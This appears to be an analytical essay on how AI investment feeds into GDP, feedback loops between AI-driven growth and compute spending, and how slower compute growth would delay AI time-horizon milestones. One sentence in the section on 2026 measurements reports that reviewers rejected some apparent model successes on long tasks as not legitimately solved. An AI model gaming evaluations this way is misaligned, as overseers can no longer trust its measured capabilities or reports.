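If an American company buys a server made in Taiwan for $300,000, investment and imports both rise by $300,000, so American GDP doesn't change. GDP counts the work done within the country, such as designing chips, putting up buildings and installing equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that American companies design most AI chips and run the data centres, but manufacturers abroad make most of the chips and assemble much of the equipment.

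Estimates of how much AI contributes to growth vary widely depending on how they treat imports. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that spending on information processing equipment, software and data centres equalled 50.2 percent of American growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimate AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points to the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth. Net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, though the comparison excludes data centre construction.

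The estimates for 2025 differed in the same way. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* contrasts the view of Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, with an earlier calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. That share was so high partly because GDP barely rose in the first quarter.

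*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much smaller the economy would be without the boom. It finds that the data centre build-out alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. That is roughly $100 billion, or a sixth of what Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026. Adding the household spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6 percent. The effect is small mainly because of imports, but also because the economy was already near full employment, so higher interest rates offset part of the extra demand. Using a different method, Klein estimated the boom's direct effect in the second quarter of 2025 at 0.2 to 0.3 percent of GDP, or 0.6 percent if official statistics had fully included the largest companies' spending.

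Imports matter less for the projection because it uses world GDP, in which imports and exports cancel out. A server that the United States imports from Taiwan adds to Taiwan's output. American data therefore understate how much the building boom adds to world output, although they correctly show how little it adds to American output.

### Growth from building and growth from productivity

Building data centres raises GDP growth only while spending on them is increasing. The contribution of AI investment to growth is roughly

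its share of GDP × its own growth rate.

In the central projection, AI investment grows about 57 percent a year after inflation until it reaches the ceiling. When its share of world GDP is 3 percent, it contributes up to 0.03 × 57, or 1.7 percentage points, to world growth. If 3 percent is the ceiling and investment then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3 percent a year, the contribution falls to 0.03 × 3, or about 0.1 points. The actual drop in growth would be smaller, because AI investment takes some workers and materials from other projects, and they could return to those projects. A forecaster should still not assume that growth measured during the boom will continue at the ceiling.

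An actual decline in investment would reduce growth further. Furman's model is roughly symmetric, so if the build-out ended and share prices lost their AI gains, GDP would lose about the 0.6 percent it had gained. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) considers a $3 trillion fall in the stock market's value. It uses research suggesting that households spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, which would reduce yearly consumption by about $80 billion, or a quarter of a percent of GDP. Neither effect alone would be large enough to cause a recession, but a disorderly fall in the markets could make companies and households much more cautious.

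Using AI to produce more can support compute spending for much longer. If AI permanently raises world output by 10 percent, a fixed share of that output buys 10 percent more computing capacity each year than it otherwise would. Some of the extra output comes directly from data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the services sold by new AI data centres could soon add about as much to American GDP as investment in them had, assuming the prices and rates of use of early 2026. This income lasts as long as customers keep paying and owners keep replacing their equipment.

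The larger hope is that AI will make the rest of the economy more productive. BLS reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak period, but only to its normal rate.

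AI probably caused little of the recovery. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, finds that AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth so far. It attributes the recent improvement mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and notes that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. Larger effects may therefore come as companies learn to use the technology. But even if AI had caused the whole 0.8 percentage point increase, and the rest of the world matched it, compute growth at the ceiling would rise only from 1.44x to 1.45x a year.

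In Wachter and Wachter's middle scenario, AI adds about 2.6 percent a year to output, which would require American productivity to grow by roughly 4 to 5 percent a year. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but it would have to keep up that pace for years.

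## When AI-driven growth and compute spending reinforce each other

The calculations so far have taken the economy's growth rate as given. But if AI raises output, the extra output pays for more compute, which makes better AI and raises output again. A weak feedback loop would lift compute growth only slightly above 1.44x a year at the ceiling, while a strong one could restore the old pace or exceed it.

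### The simplest loop

Suppose the world spends a fixed share of its output on compute, and training compute T grows in step with the compute stock. Let m be the elasticity of output with respect to compute. Yearly purchases of compute are then proportional to T^m. Ignoring chips that wear out,

dT/dt = kT^m, so growth of T = kT^(m − 1),

where k is a constant. If m is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute raises output only tenfold. Purchases become ten times smaller relative to the stock, and growth slows. If m is 1.5, the same increase raises output a thousandfold, and growth speeds up. The loop therefore accelerates by itself only if a 1 percent rise in compute raises output by more than 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no growth in inputs from outside the loop.

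Two outside inputs do grow, however. The economy would expand about 3 percent a year without AI, and chips get cheaper. Compute at a fixed share grows as fast as output and price-performance combined, and output grows at its background rate plus m times the growth of compute. Solving the two equations gives a steady rate for any m below 1:

growth of T = (background growth + growth of price-performance) / (1 − m).

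| Output gain from 1% more compute (m) | Compute growth per year | World GDP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44x | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1.50x | 7% |
| 0.25% | 1.63x | 16% |
| 0.5% | 2.1x | 49% |
| 0.76% | 4.5x | about 220% |
| Above 1% | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

Compute could therefore return to its old path if m were 0.76, well below the level at which the loop would become self-sustaining. The economy would still have to more than triple every year. Forecasts of 3 to 7 percent growth imply that m is 0.1 or less.

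The elasticity m combines two links, from compute to capability and from capability to output. For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Models gain roughly 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit of its natural logarithm). For the loop to accelerate, those 6.5 points must also raise output at least 2.7-fold, so each point must raise output by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent with continuous compounding. Cunningham and colleagues also give a 15 percent threshold, but it applies to research effort rather than output.

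The actual effect on output is much smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If each point had raised output by 15 percent, the world economy would have grown almost twelvefold. It has grown 5 to 6 percent since then, so even if AI had caused all of that growth, each point would have added about a third of a percent. This means m is at most 0.02, and compute growth at the ceiling is at most 1.45x a year.

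Companies don't expect a large effect soon either. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yotzov and colleagues' survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

These figures probably understate the long-run effect, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. The elasticity could also rise sharply if AI became able to do whole jobs instead of parts of them. Past data are little help in estimating how large it would be then.

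### Adding data and AI research

A richer economy can buy more compute, but it also produces more data to train on and can pay for more AI research. The full condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper includes all three and uses eight elasticities.

| Symbol | If this rises 1 percent | this rises by the given percentage |
|---|---|---|
| y | AI capability | Economic output |
| c | Training compute | AI capability |
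| d | Data | AI capability |
| a | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| r | AI capability | Speed of algorithmic improvement |
| x | Compute for experiments | Speed of algorithmic improvement |
| k | Compute for running AI researchers | Speed of algorithmic improvement |
| q | Algorithmic efficiency already reached | Speed of algorithmic improvement |

The condition follows from tracing a 1 percent rise in capability around every route and adding up how much further capability it produces.

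Output rises by y percent. If the share of output spent on compute and data stays fixed, both eventually rise by y percent too, and together they raise capability by y(c + d) percent.

Meanwhile, better AI speeds up research by r percent, and the additional research compute speeds it up by another y(x + k) percent. Ideas usually get harder to find, so q is below 1, and the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by 1 − q percent for every 1 percent gain already made. Faster research therefore raises efficiency by 1/(1 − q) percent for each percent of extra speed before growth returns to its earlier rate. Multiplying by a converts the gain in efficiency into capability. Growth accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1:

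ar / (1 − q) + y(c + d) + ay(x + k) / (1 − q) > 1.

The first term represents AI improving its own algorithms. It would remain even if AI had no effect on the economy, and it has so far been below 1 on Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration. The second term represents the simple loop with data added. The third represents economic growth funding research compute.

Because the terms add up, none of them has to be strong alone. As an illustration, measure capability so that 1 percent more compute or efficiency raises it by 1 percent, which makes c and a equal to 1. Leave out data, and let q be 0.5, r be 0.25 and x + k be 0.4. The condition becomes

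0.5 + y + 0.8y > 1,

so y has to exceed 0.28. In the simple loop it had to exceed 1. On the ECI scale, each point would have to raise output by a little over 4 percent instead of 15, which is still more than ten times what the growth figures allow for today.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result. They model the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips might let software researchers run more experiments. Growth accelerates if these technological links and the economic loop together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

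In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that the model's output becomes infinite at a finite date, which in reality could only mean extremely fast growth until something outside the model stopped it. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The result depends on automation that hasn't happened yet. Halperin, one of the coauthors, also argues that GDP may limit AI's growth. The two views are consistent, since compute growth might slow before software research is fully automated.

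The condition makes two simplifications that directly affect the projection. First, it assumes that compute rises one for one with output, although buying chips rapidly pushes up their price. Second, it applies to capability in general, although AI may improve much faster at optimising algorithms than at the broad range of work that makes up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues show that research could then accelerate without GDP accelerating too, so the extra output needed to pay for compute would never appear.

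### Why the loop is stronger for a company

Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can also stand for the revenue of a single AI company. Better AI models bring in customers, whose payments buy more compute for the next one. Such loops already exist. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. Better algorithms and other factors also contributed to the revenue growth.

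A company has advantages that the world economy lacks. It can take customers from competitors and from older kinds of software, which raises its revenue by far more than it raises GDP. It can also buy more chips without raising their price much. Investors may pay for compute before the revenue exists, so a better model can increase a lab's budget by raising their expectations.

These advantages shrink as the company grows. Let v be its share of all the spending it could possibly win, and suppose 1 percent more compute raises the ratio v/(1 − v) by 1.5 percent. Then its share rises by

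1.5 × (1 − v) percent.

While the company's share of the spending, v, is tiny, revenue rises almost 1.5 percent for each 1 percent increase in compute, and growth accelerates. Once v reaches a third, revenue rises only 1 percent for the same increase, and beyond that growth slows. The 1.5 is invented, but any fixed number gives the same pattern, because a share can't exceed 1. Eventually revenue can grow only as fast as total spending.

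For the AI industry as a whole, that total is the world economy. Anthropic and OpenAI together have about $131 billion in annual revenue, or 0.1 percent of world output. If their revenue tripled every year, it would equal all of world output in six to seven years. So a strong company loop can raise AI investment to the ceiling, and probably explains much of the increase so far, but after that only the weaker loop through GDP can keep compute growing quickly.

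Part of AI's value also never reaches the companies that buy the chips. In online experiments cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers suggest that users gain substantially more than the companies earn. That surplus makes people better off but doesn't finance any compute.

Another feedback loop could raise the limit that the economy places on compute spending. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) argues that AI shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save more of it than other people do. Over time their saving lowers interest rates, which makes more AI capital worth building. In the paper's model, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. Realistic share prices alone would not move it from the low level to the high one, but a period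 of excessive optimism could, and the high level could last after share prices fell.

Wachter and Wachter expect AI to raise interest rates instead. Both predictions could be right at different times, with rates rising during the build-out and falling once capital owners receive more of the income. But Caballero's mechanism can't replace the lost growth in compute for long, because even if capital owners saved all their income, the world's investment share could rise only so far.

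### GATE's case for investing early

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, simulates the feedback loop between AI-driven growth and compute spending. The first of its three modules models how spending becomes effective compute. Research spending makes new chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Hardware improvements require buying new chips, but better algorithms also get more effective compute from every chip already installed.

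The second module converts effective compute into automation. The user chooses how large a training run would let AI do all human tasks, and how much smaller a run could be and still have a noticeable effect. Between those two sizes, each tenfold increase in effective training compute automates an equal fraction of tasks. If full automation took 10^32 effective FLOP and the effects began at 10^28, every tenfold increase would automate another quarter of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. Extra compute at run time can let a model do somewhat more than its training alone would allow, and the rest of the compute runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks.

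The third module calculates output from tasks, ordinary capital and resources in fixed supply. Tasks complement each other, so the ones that AI can't do hold back the economy. A planner then divides output between consumption, compute, research and ordinary capital, and the loop starts again.

Expanding quickly is expensive in *GATE*. Let g be the capacity bought in a year as a fraction of the existing compute stock. The price rises above the normal one by the factor

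[(1 + bg)^χ − 1] / (χbg),

where b and χ set how severe the shortages are. With illustrative values of 1 for b and 3 for χ, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times the normal price per unit. Adding as much as the whole stock costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding twice the stock costs 4.3 times. About 30 percent of the stock also loses its usefulness every year.

Even with these costs, the simulation's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 21 percent of world output, according to Epoch AI. That is twice the highest ceiling in the projection and not far below the 27 percent of output that the world invests in total. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project is a $500 billion commitment spread over several years.

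The planner invests so much because it knows that automation will yield returns, and when. Once AI can do a task, the economy can add digital workers far faster than people can raise and train human ones. The planner also counts all of society's gains, including those no company could charge for. Expanding faster costs more, so starting early and building steadily is cheaper than building everything at once just before the largest benefits arrive.

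Real investors don't have this certainty. *GATE* has two optional parts meant to capture reasons for investing less. In one, the planner learns gradually how much compute automation needs, and in the other, it ignores some of the wider benefits of research. The $25 trillion figure is therefore better evidence of how valuable full automation would be than of how much anyone will spend. It also suggests that a government convinced of the model's assumptions might accept a spending ceiling far above what private returns would support.

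Epoch AI warns that *GATE*'s numerical predictions are much less reliable than its general patterns, and that the program sometimes fails to find the best solution. The model also leaves out shortages of data, the creation of new tasks, and technical progress unrelated to AI. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of hardware and software and called the model "an impressive achievement". But the date when rapid growth begins depends heavily on how much compute full automation needs, which nobody knows.

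Epoch AI's researchers concede that the *GATE* model must be missing some bottlenecks, but they worry that adding bottlenecks until growth looks reasonable would amount to choosing the answer in advance. After working with the model, they came to think explosive growth could occur in a wider range of circumstances than they had expected.

### How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

A fully automated economy would still need factories, mines and power stations, which take time to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis, estimates how quickly such an economy could reproduce its physical capital using current production methods.

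The calculation uses American data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others, how much equipment it needs, and how fast that equipment wears out. If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output must go to one of three uses:

output = materials used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital.

New capital equals the growth rate times the capital each industry needs. The largest growth rate at which all industries' accounts balance is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

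The simpler formula used earlier, with 39 cents of output per dollar of capital and 7 percent depreciation, gives about 32 percent growth if the economy invests all its output. Growth can be faster in the industry data because the economy can change what it makes. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of production and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, while the shares of services and consumer goods fall.

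In this analysis, replacing workers is cheap. It assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in about six weeks. For mental work, it assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, so a server with eight AI chips can replace more than a hundred workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

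The table shows how much the economy would grow if factories were staffed day and night but stopped for normal maintenance, and if they never stopped. An automated economy would probably fall between the two. The compute columns assume a fixed spending share and add the usual 1.4x improvement in price-performance, which is not part of the analysis.

| Costs included, each added to those above | Economy, normal maintenance | Compute | Economy, no stops | Compute |
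|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical capital only, with free labour | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4.0x | 5.6x |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 2.2x | 3.1x | 3.5x | 4.9x |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 2.0x | 2.8x | 3.3x | 4.6x |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.8x | 2.5x | 2.6x | 3.6x |
| Some output consumed | 1.4x | 1.9x | 1.8x | 2.5x |

With building delays included, even an economy that reinvests all its output and runs its machines nonstop would grow more slowly than the 3.2x a year needed to keep compute on its old trend. If people consume part of the output, compute grows 1.9x to 2.5x a year, about as fast as purchases of computing capacity grow in the central projection before spending reaches the ceiling. Full automation with today's methods would undo much of the slowdown but would not restore the old trend.

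The delays in the table are short, averaging six months for structures and one month for equipment. If the delays were two years for structures and six months for equipment, growth with normal maintenance would be about 1.6x a year, before counting extra mining costs or consumption. New cutting-edge chip factories take four to five years, and the industry averages may understate how hard it is to double their number every year or two.

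Energy could be a larger obstacle than metals. According to the analysis, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. If the energy came from either solar power and batteries or nuclear power instead, growth would fall from 2.2x a year to about 1.6x. Both figures assume normal maintenance and leave out delays and consumption.

The computing needed to match a brain is even less certain, with plausible estimates spanning a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as assumed, the 2.2x also falls to about 1.6x. All these rates apply only once the economy has shifted into heavy industry, which would take several years.

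These rates are upper bounds only for present production methods. If AI also invented better methods, the economy could grow faster, and the analysis describes its result as a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects such improvements. With fixed technology, a fully automated economy grows at a fast but steady rate, and growth accelerates only if technology improves.

### Trammell's doubts about growth models

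In an interview with Epoch AI, Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist who also worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, criticised *GATE* for assuming that some known amount of compute leads to full automation, and especially for how it fills in the path between now and then. He said the interpolation "just seems totally made up". He would rather extrapolate from the tasks that AI has actually taken over, or from the length of the tasks it can complete. Anson Ho of Epoch AI agreed that the interpolation was largely invented, but asked what could replace it until such data exist.

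Trammell also doubts that work divides neatly into tasks. He gave the example of someone who must send him an email and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI might write the email faster, but she would still have to make the call, and learning what the AI wrote could take her longer than writing the email herself. In that case, automating the email saves no time until AI can also make the call.

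This would make the economic effects of AI arrive later than task-based models predict, and then more suddenly. The measured elasticity of output would stay near zero for years before jumping, so today's low figure would be a poor guide to later values. The eventual gains might also be larger than the models predict, because one AI system could remember and connect far more work than any person can.

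Trammell objects that the standard model of research, named after the economist Charles Jones, sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so a sudden enormous increase in AI researchers produces almost unlimited progress immediately. He thinks progress in any short period must have a maximum, because people working on the same project have to understand what the others are doing. However, larger AI systems might coordinate much better than separate human minds, so the standard model could underestimate progress as well as overestimate it.

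Competition might weaken the loop too. Companies pay for research because they expect to profit from it before somebody copies or surpasses it. If a rival releases a better model within months, the first company may never recover its costs, even if its research benefits everyone else. Trammell mentions evidence from James Bessen that research spending increasingly goes into overtaking competitors and adds less to total output. If that is right, some of what economists measure as ideas getting harder to find is due to companies taking business from each other, and the estimates of q are too low.

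Even after full automation, measured GDP might grow more slowly than expected. A new product starts as a small share of the economy, takes a larger share as it gets cheaper, and then loses share once people have plenty of it. GDP growth gives the most weight to products in the middle of this cycle. Goods that had become almost free would hardly count, while newer ones that were still hard to make could hold the average down. Trammell still thinks growth of around ten times today's rate is more likely than not within fifty years.

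Compute could grow quickly even if measured GDP grew slowly. If factories produced many more chips while GDP rose only modestly, chips would become much cheaper relative to everything else, and the gain would appear in price-performance instead of GDP. A forecaster who combined the low GDP figure with the old 1.4x for price-performance would underestimate the growth in compute.

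## Translating slower compute growth into slower AI progress

In the central projection, training compute grows about 4.5x a year until around 2028, then 2.2x a year, and 1.44x a year once AI spending reaches its ceiling. AI would keep improving even then, because developers also find better algorithms. How much progress slows depends largely on whether developers can keep finding these without a rapidly growing supply of chips for experiments.

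### A model in which algorithms follow compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that they can't. Their model has two equations. The first is

H = F(A × C),

where H is the time horizon at 50 percent reliability, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. The function F converts effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. The second equation describes research:

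dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ measures how much faster research goes when E increases. A positive β means that each percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

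growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Let γ be the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the first equation then gives

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute if γ, λ and β are constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that γ is constant because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If that relationship continues, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

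But steady past growth is weak evidence for this, because anything else that rose steadily over those years, including the number of researchers, would fit just as well. The conclusion depends on the second equation, in which experimental compute is the only input to research and extra researchers, human or AI, contribute nothing.

Including human researchers in the model makes a modest difference. Using estimates for OpenAI, where staff numbers have grown 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. On the same estimates, if compute growth fell from 4.5x to 1.44x, the time horizon would grow at about a third of its old rate, compared with a quarter in the basic model. But a company whose budget has stopped growing quickly would probably hire more slowly too.

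### The test on two model families

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are model families, each trained in several sizes with nearly the same methods. Comparing sizes within a family therefore shows the effect of compute when algorithms stay fixed. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also had direct measurements on tasks from METR, the evaluation group that developed the time horizon, but these measurements were less careful than usual. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained about 91 percent of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (R-squared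 of 0.906).

The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. Correcting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949. The slope γ is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This result supports the first equation over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, though only in two families. It can't support the second equation, because the test holds algorithms fixed and so can't show what improves them.

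### Why harder milestones slip more

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, which run to 2030. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029 to 2030 rate after 2030, and that computing would get cheaper as fast as it had since 2018. In their forecast, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

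The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the progress that remains when it begins. Suppose growth in the time horizon falls from g₁ to g₂, and AI would have reached a milestone n years later on the old trend. The milestone is then late by

n × (g₁/g₂ − 1) years.

If compute growth falls from 4.5x to 1.44x, g₁/g₂ is about 4.1. A milestone that was one year away is then delayed by about three years, and one that was two years away by about six. AI reaches any given task length later at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, so more of the remaining progress toward the 80 percent milestone happens at the slow rate.

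Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. The Llama and Qwen data still curve slightly after the correction. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker include this curve in their forecast, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

### What the 2026 measurements show

AI is well ahead of the trend behind this forecast. Under the old trend, the time horizon doubled every seven months, so a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2029 implies a horizon of roughly two to five hours in early 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from that time, as about 12 hours. It puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158.

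Starting from a 12-hour horizon, AI would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2028 at the old pace and in mid-2027 at the newer one. Both dates come before OpenAI's projected slowdown would have much effect, so most of the four-year delay would disappear. AI would still be delayed in handling longer tasks and in working more reliably.

| Compute growth per year | Doubling time, starting from the old trend | Doubling time, starting from the trend since 2023 |
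|---|---|---|
| 4.5x | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2.2x | 13 months | 8 months |
| 1.44x | 29 months | 17 months |

The faster trend is also evidence against the model. If the time horizon's growth had sped up only because of compute, compute growth would have had to rise from 4.5x to about 12x a year, and no published estimate shows a rise close to that. New training methods may explain the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. Gains of that kind might not continue.

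But measurements at this level are less reliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, with too few tasks left that the best models can't do. Metavert lists several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for which METR has published no time horizon, and reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had not solved them legitimately. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

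Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend fitted partly to that easier range may overstate how much progress further increases in compute will bring.

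### The case for progress on a fixed compute stock

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought whether automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves faster and faster without additional chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can find further improvements. The argument is easiest to see by replacing experimental compute in the research equation with total research effort R:

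dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × R^λ.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort (R) depends only on the number of researchers, R rises in proportion to efficiency (A). The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, which is too close to 1 to tell whether progress would accelerate.

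The answer changes if research also needs compute for experiments. The same estimates attribute about 67 percent of research effort to labour and 33 percent to compute. If chips stay fixed and only labour grows, the relevant figure falls to 0.64 (0.95 × 0.67). Automation could still produce a large jump in efficiency, but each further improvement would speed up research by less than was needed to sustain the pace, so progress would slow again.

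The best recent evidence that AI labour can speed up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

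In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, this couldn't happen, because progress speeds up only when compute growth does. But the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not the more plausible view that compute will hold research back later. Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year during this period, so its experience shows that AI labour can speed up research while experiments also expand. Doing so with a fixed number of chips would be much harder.

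A smaller experiment measures the help researchers get more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up. The task had a clear measure of success, which most research decisions lack.

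Full automation of AI research still seems some way off. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, was substantially better at tasks with easily checked answers, but judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour can replace compute, using the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which companies increase compute per worker when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, enough AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

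The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 combinations of company and year. The model has two versions. In one, research depends on total experimental compute. In the other, it depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, and each of those experiments takes more compute as the models grow.

| Version | Elasticity of substitution |
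|---|---|
| Total experimental compute | 2.58 |
| Total experimental compute, from 2020 only | 1.49 |
| Total experimental compute, with a different measure of compute prices | 0.89 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0 |

The two main results support opposite conclusions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

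Neither result is strong evidence. The first falls below 1 when Whitfill and Wu measure compute prices differently. The second has a more basic problem. They lacked data on experimental compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

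Even if near-frontier experiments are essential, a company can still run as many of them when compute growth slows, as long as growth in its experimental compute and in the size of its training runs slows together. In this version of the model, compute limits how much AI researchers can speed up progress, but slower compute growth does not by itself reduce research effort.

AI might also need fewer large experiments than human researchers do. A researcher who can predict a large model's behaviour from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute can run a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. If AI became better than people at such predictions, the same chips would support much more research. Whitfill and Wu hold this ability fixed when they derive their conditions for an intelligence explosion.

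### Gains that appear only at large scale

Better algorithms may also need large training runs to be useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. It measures how much more compute a small model needs to reach the same performance when individual improvements are removed. Together, the improvements tested made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that researchers commonly used for language before 2017.

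Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 7.9x to 29x as they raised the required performance, and reached 352x when they extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data added another 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains the researchers could explain.

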